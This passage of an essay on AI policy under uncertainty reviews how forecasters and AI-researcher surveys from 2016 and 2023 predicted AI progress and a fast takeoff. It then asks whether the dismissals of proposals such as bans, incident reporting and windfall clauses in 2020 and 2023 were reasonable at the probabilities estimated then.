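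Forecasters who expected slower progress have a poor recent record too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result.

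Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. So far, AI's abilities have improved faster than most experts predicted, while the economy has changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. These trends don't settle whether a takeoff is coming.

According to the threshold table, someone who puts *p* at 50% should support all three kinds of proposal. At 5%, they should support only the kind that is useful either way, along with preparation for the others if preparing carries little risk of mistaken adoption. thezvi reaches a similar conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and thinks a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

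The two camps have already found some policies of this kind. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that governments need to be able to follow what the AI industry is doing.

### Were the dismissals of 2020 and 2023 reasonable?

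In 2020, the main survey of AI researchers was the one Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016. Respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching that point. Treating the two judgments as independent, which is a simplification, gives a 1% chance of a fast takeoff beginning by 2025 and a 5% chance by 2061.

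Both figures are below the illustrative thresholds of 10% and 25%. These forecasts made it reasonable in 2020 not to campaign for a ban, or for anything else that would help only in a fast takeoff. The 5% figure would still have justified some cheap preparation if it stayed useful for decades. A method for proving what a chip has computed might last that long, but a treaty with a fixed compute limit would soon be out of date.

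In a larger survey by the same group in October 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This made it harder to dismiss a proposal for assuming short timelines, though it didn't show that a takeoff would be fast. The answers depended heavily on the wording. When respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the forecast reached a 50% chance only by 2116. Nobody could confidently rule short timelines in or out on this evidence.

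Cowen had a point about the lack of models. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had published a long quantitative model in 2020, but it estimated when transformative AI would arrive (with a median of about 2050), not how it would cause a catastrophe. Still, Cowen's complaint was a poor reason to reject the items on Muehlhauser's list that didn't depend on a catastrophe, such as incident reporting. Muehlhauser had also written that being *able* to slow AI in a future dangerous period mattered more than slowing it immediately, so a government could start building that ability in 2023 without believing that the dangerous period was near.

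Rejecting the windfall clause in 2020 on the grounds that powerful AI was decades away would have been a mistake, because that distance kept the expected cost of signing low.
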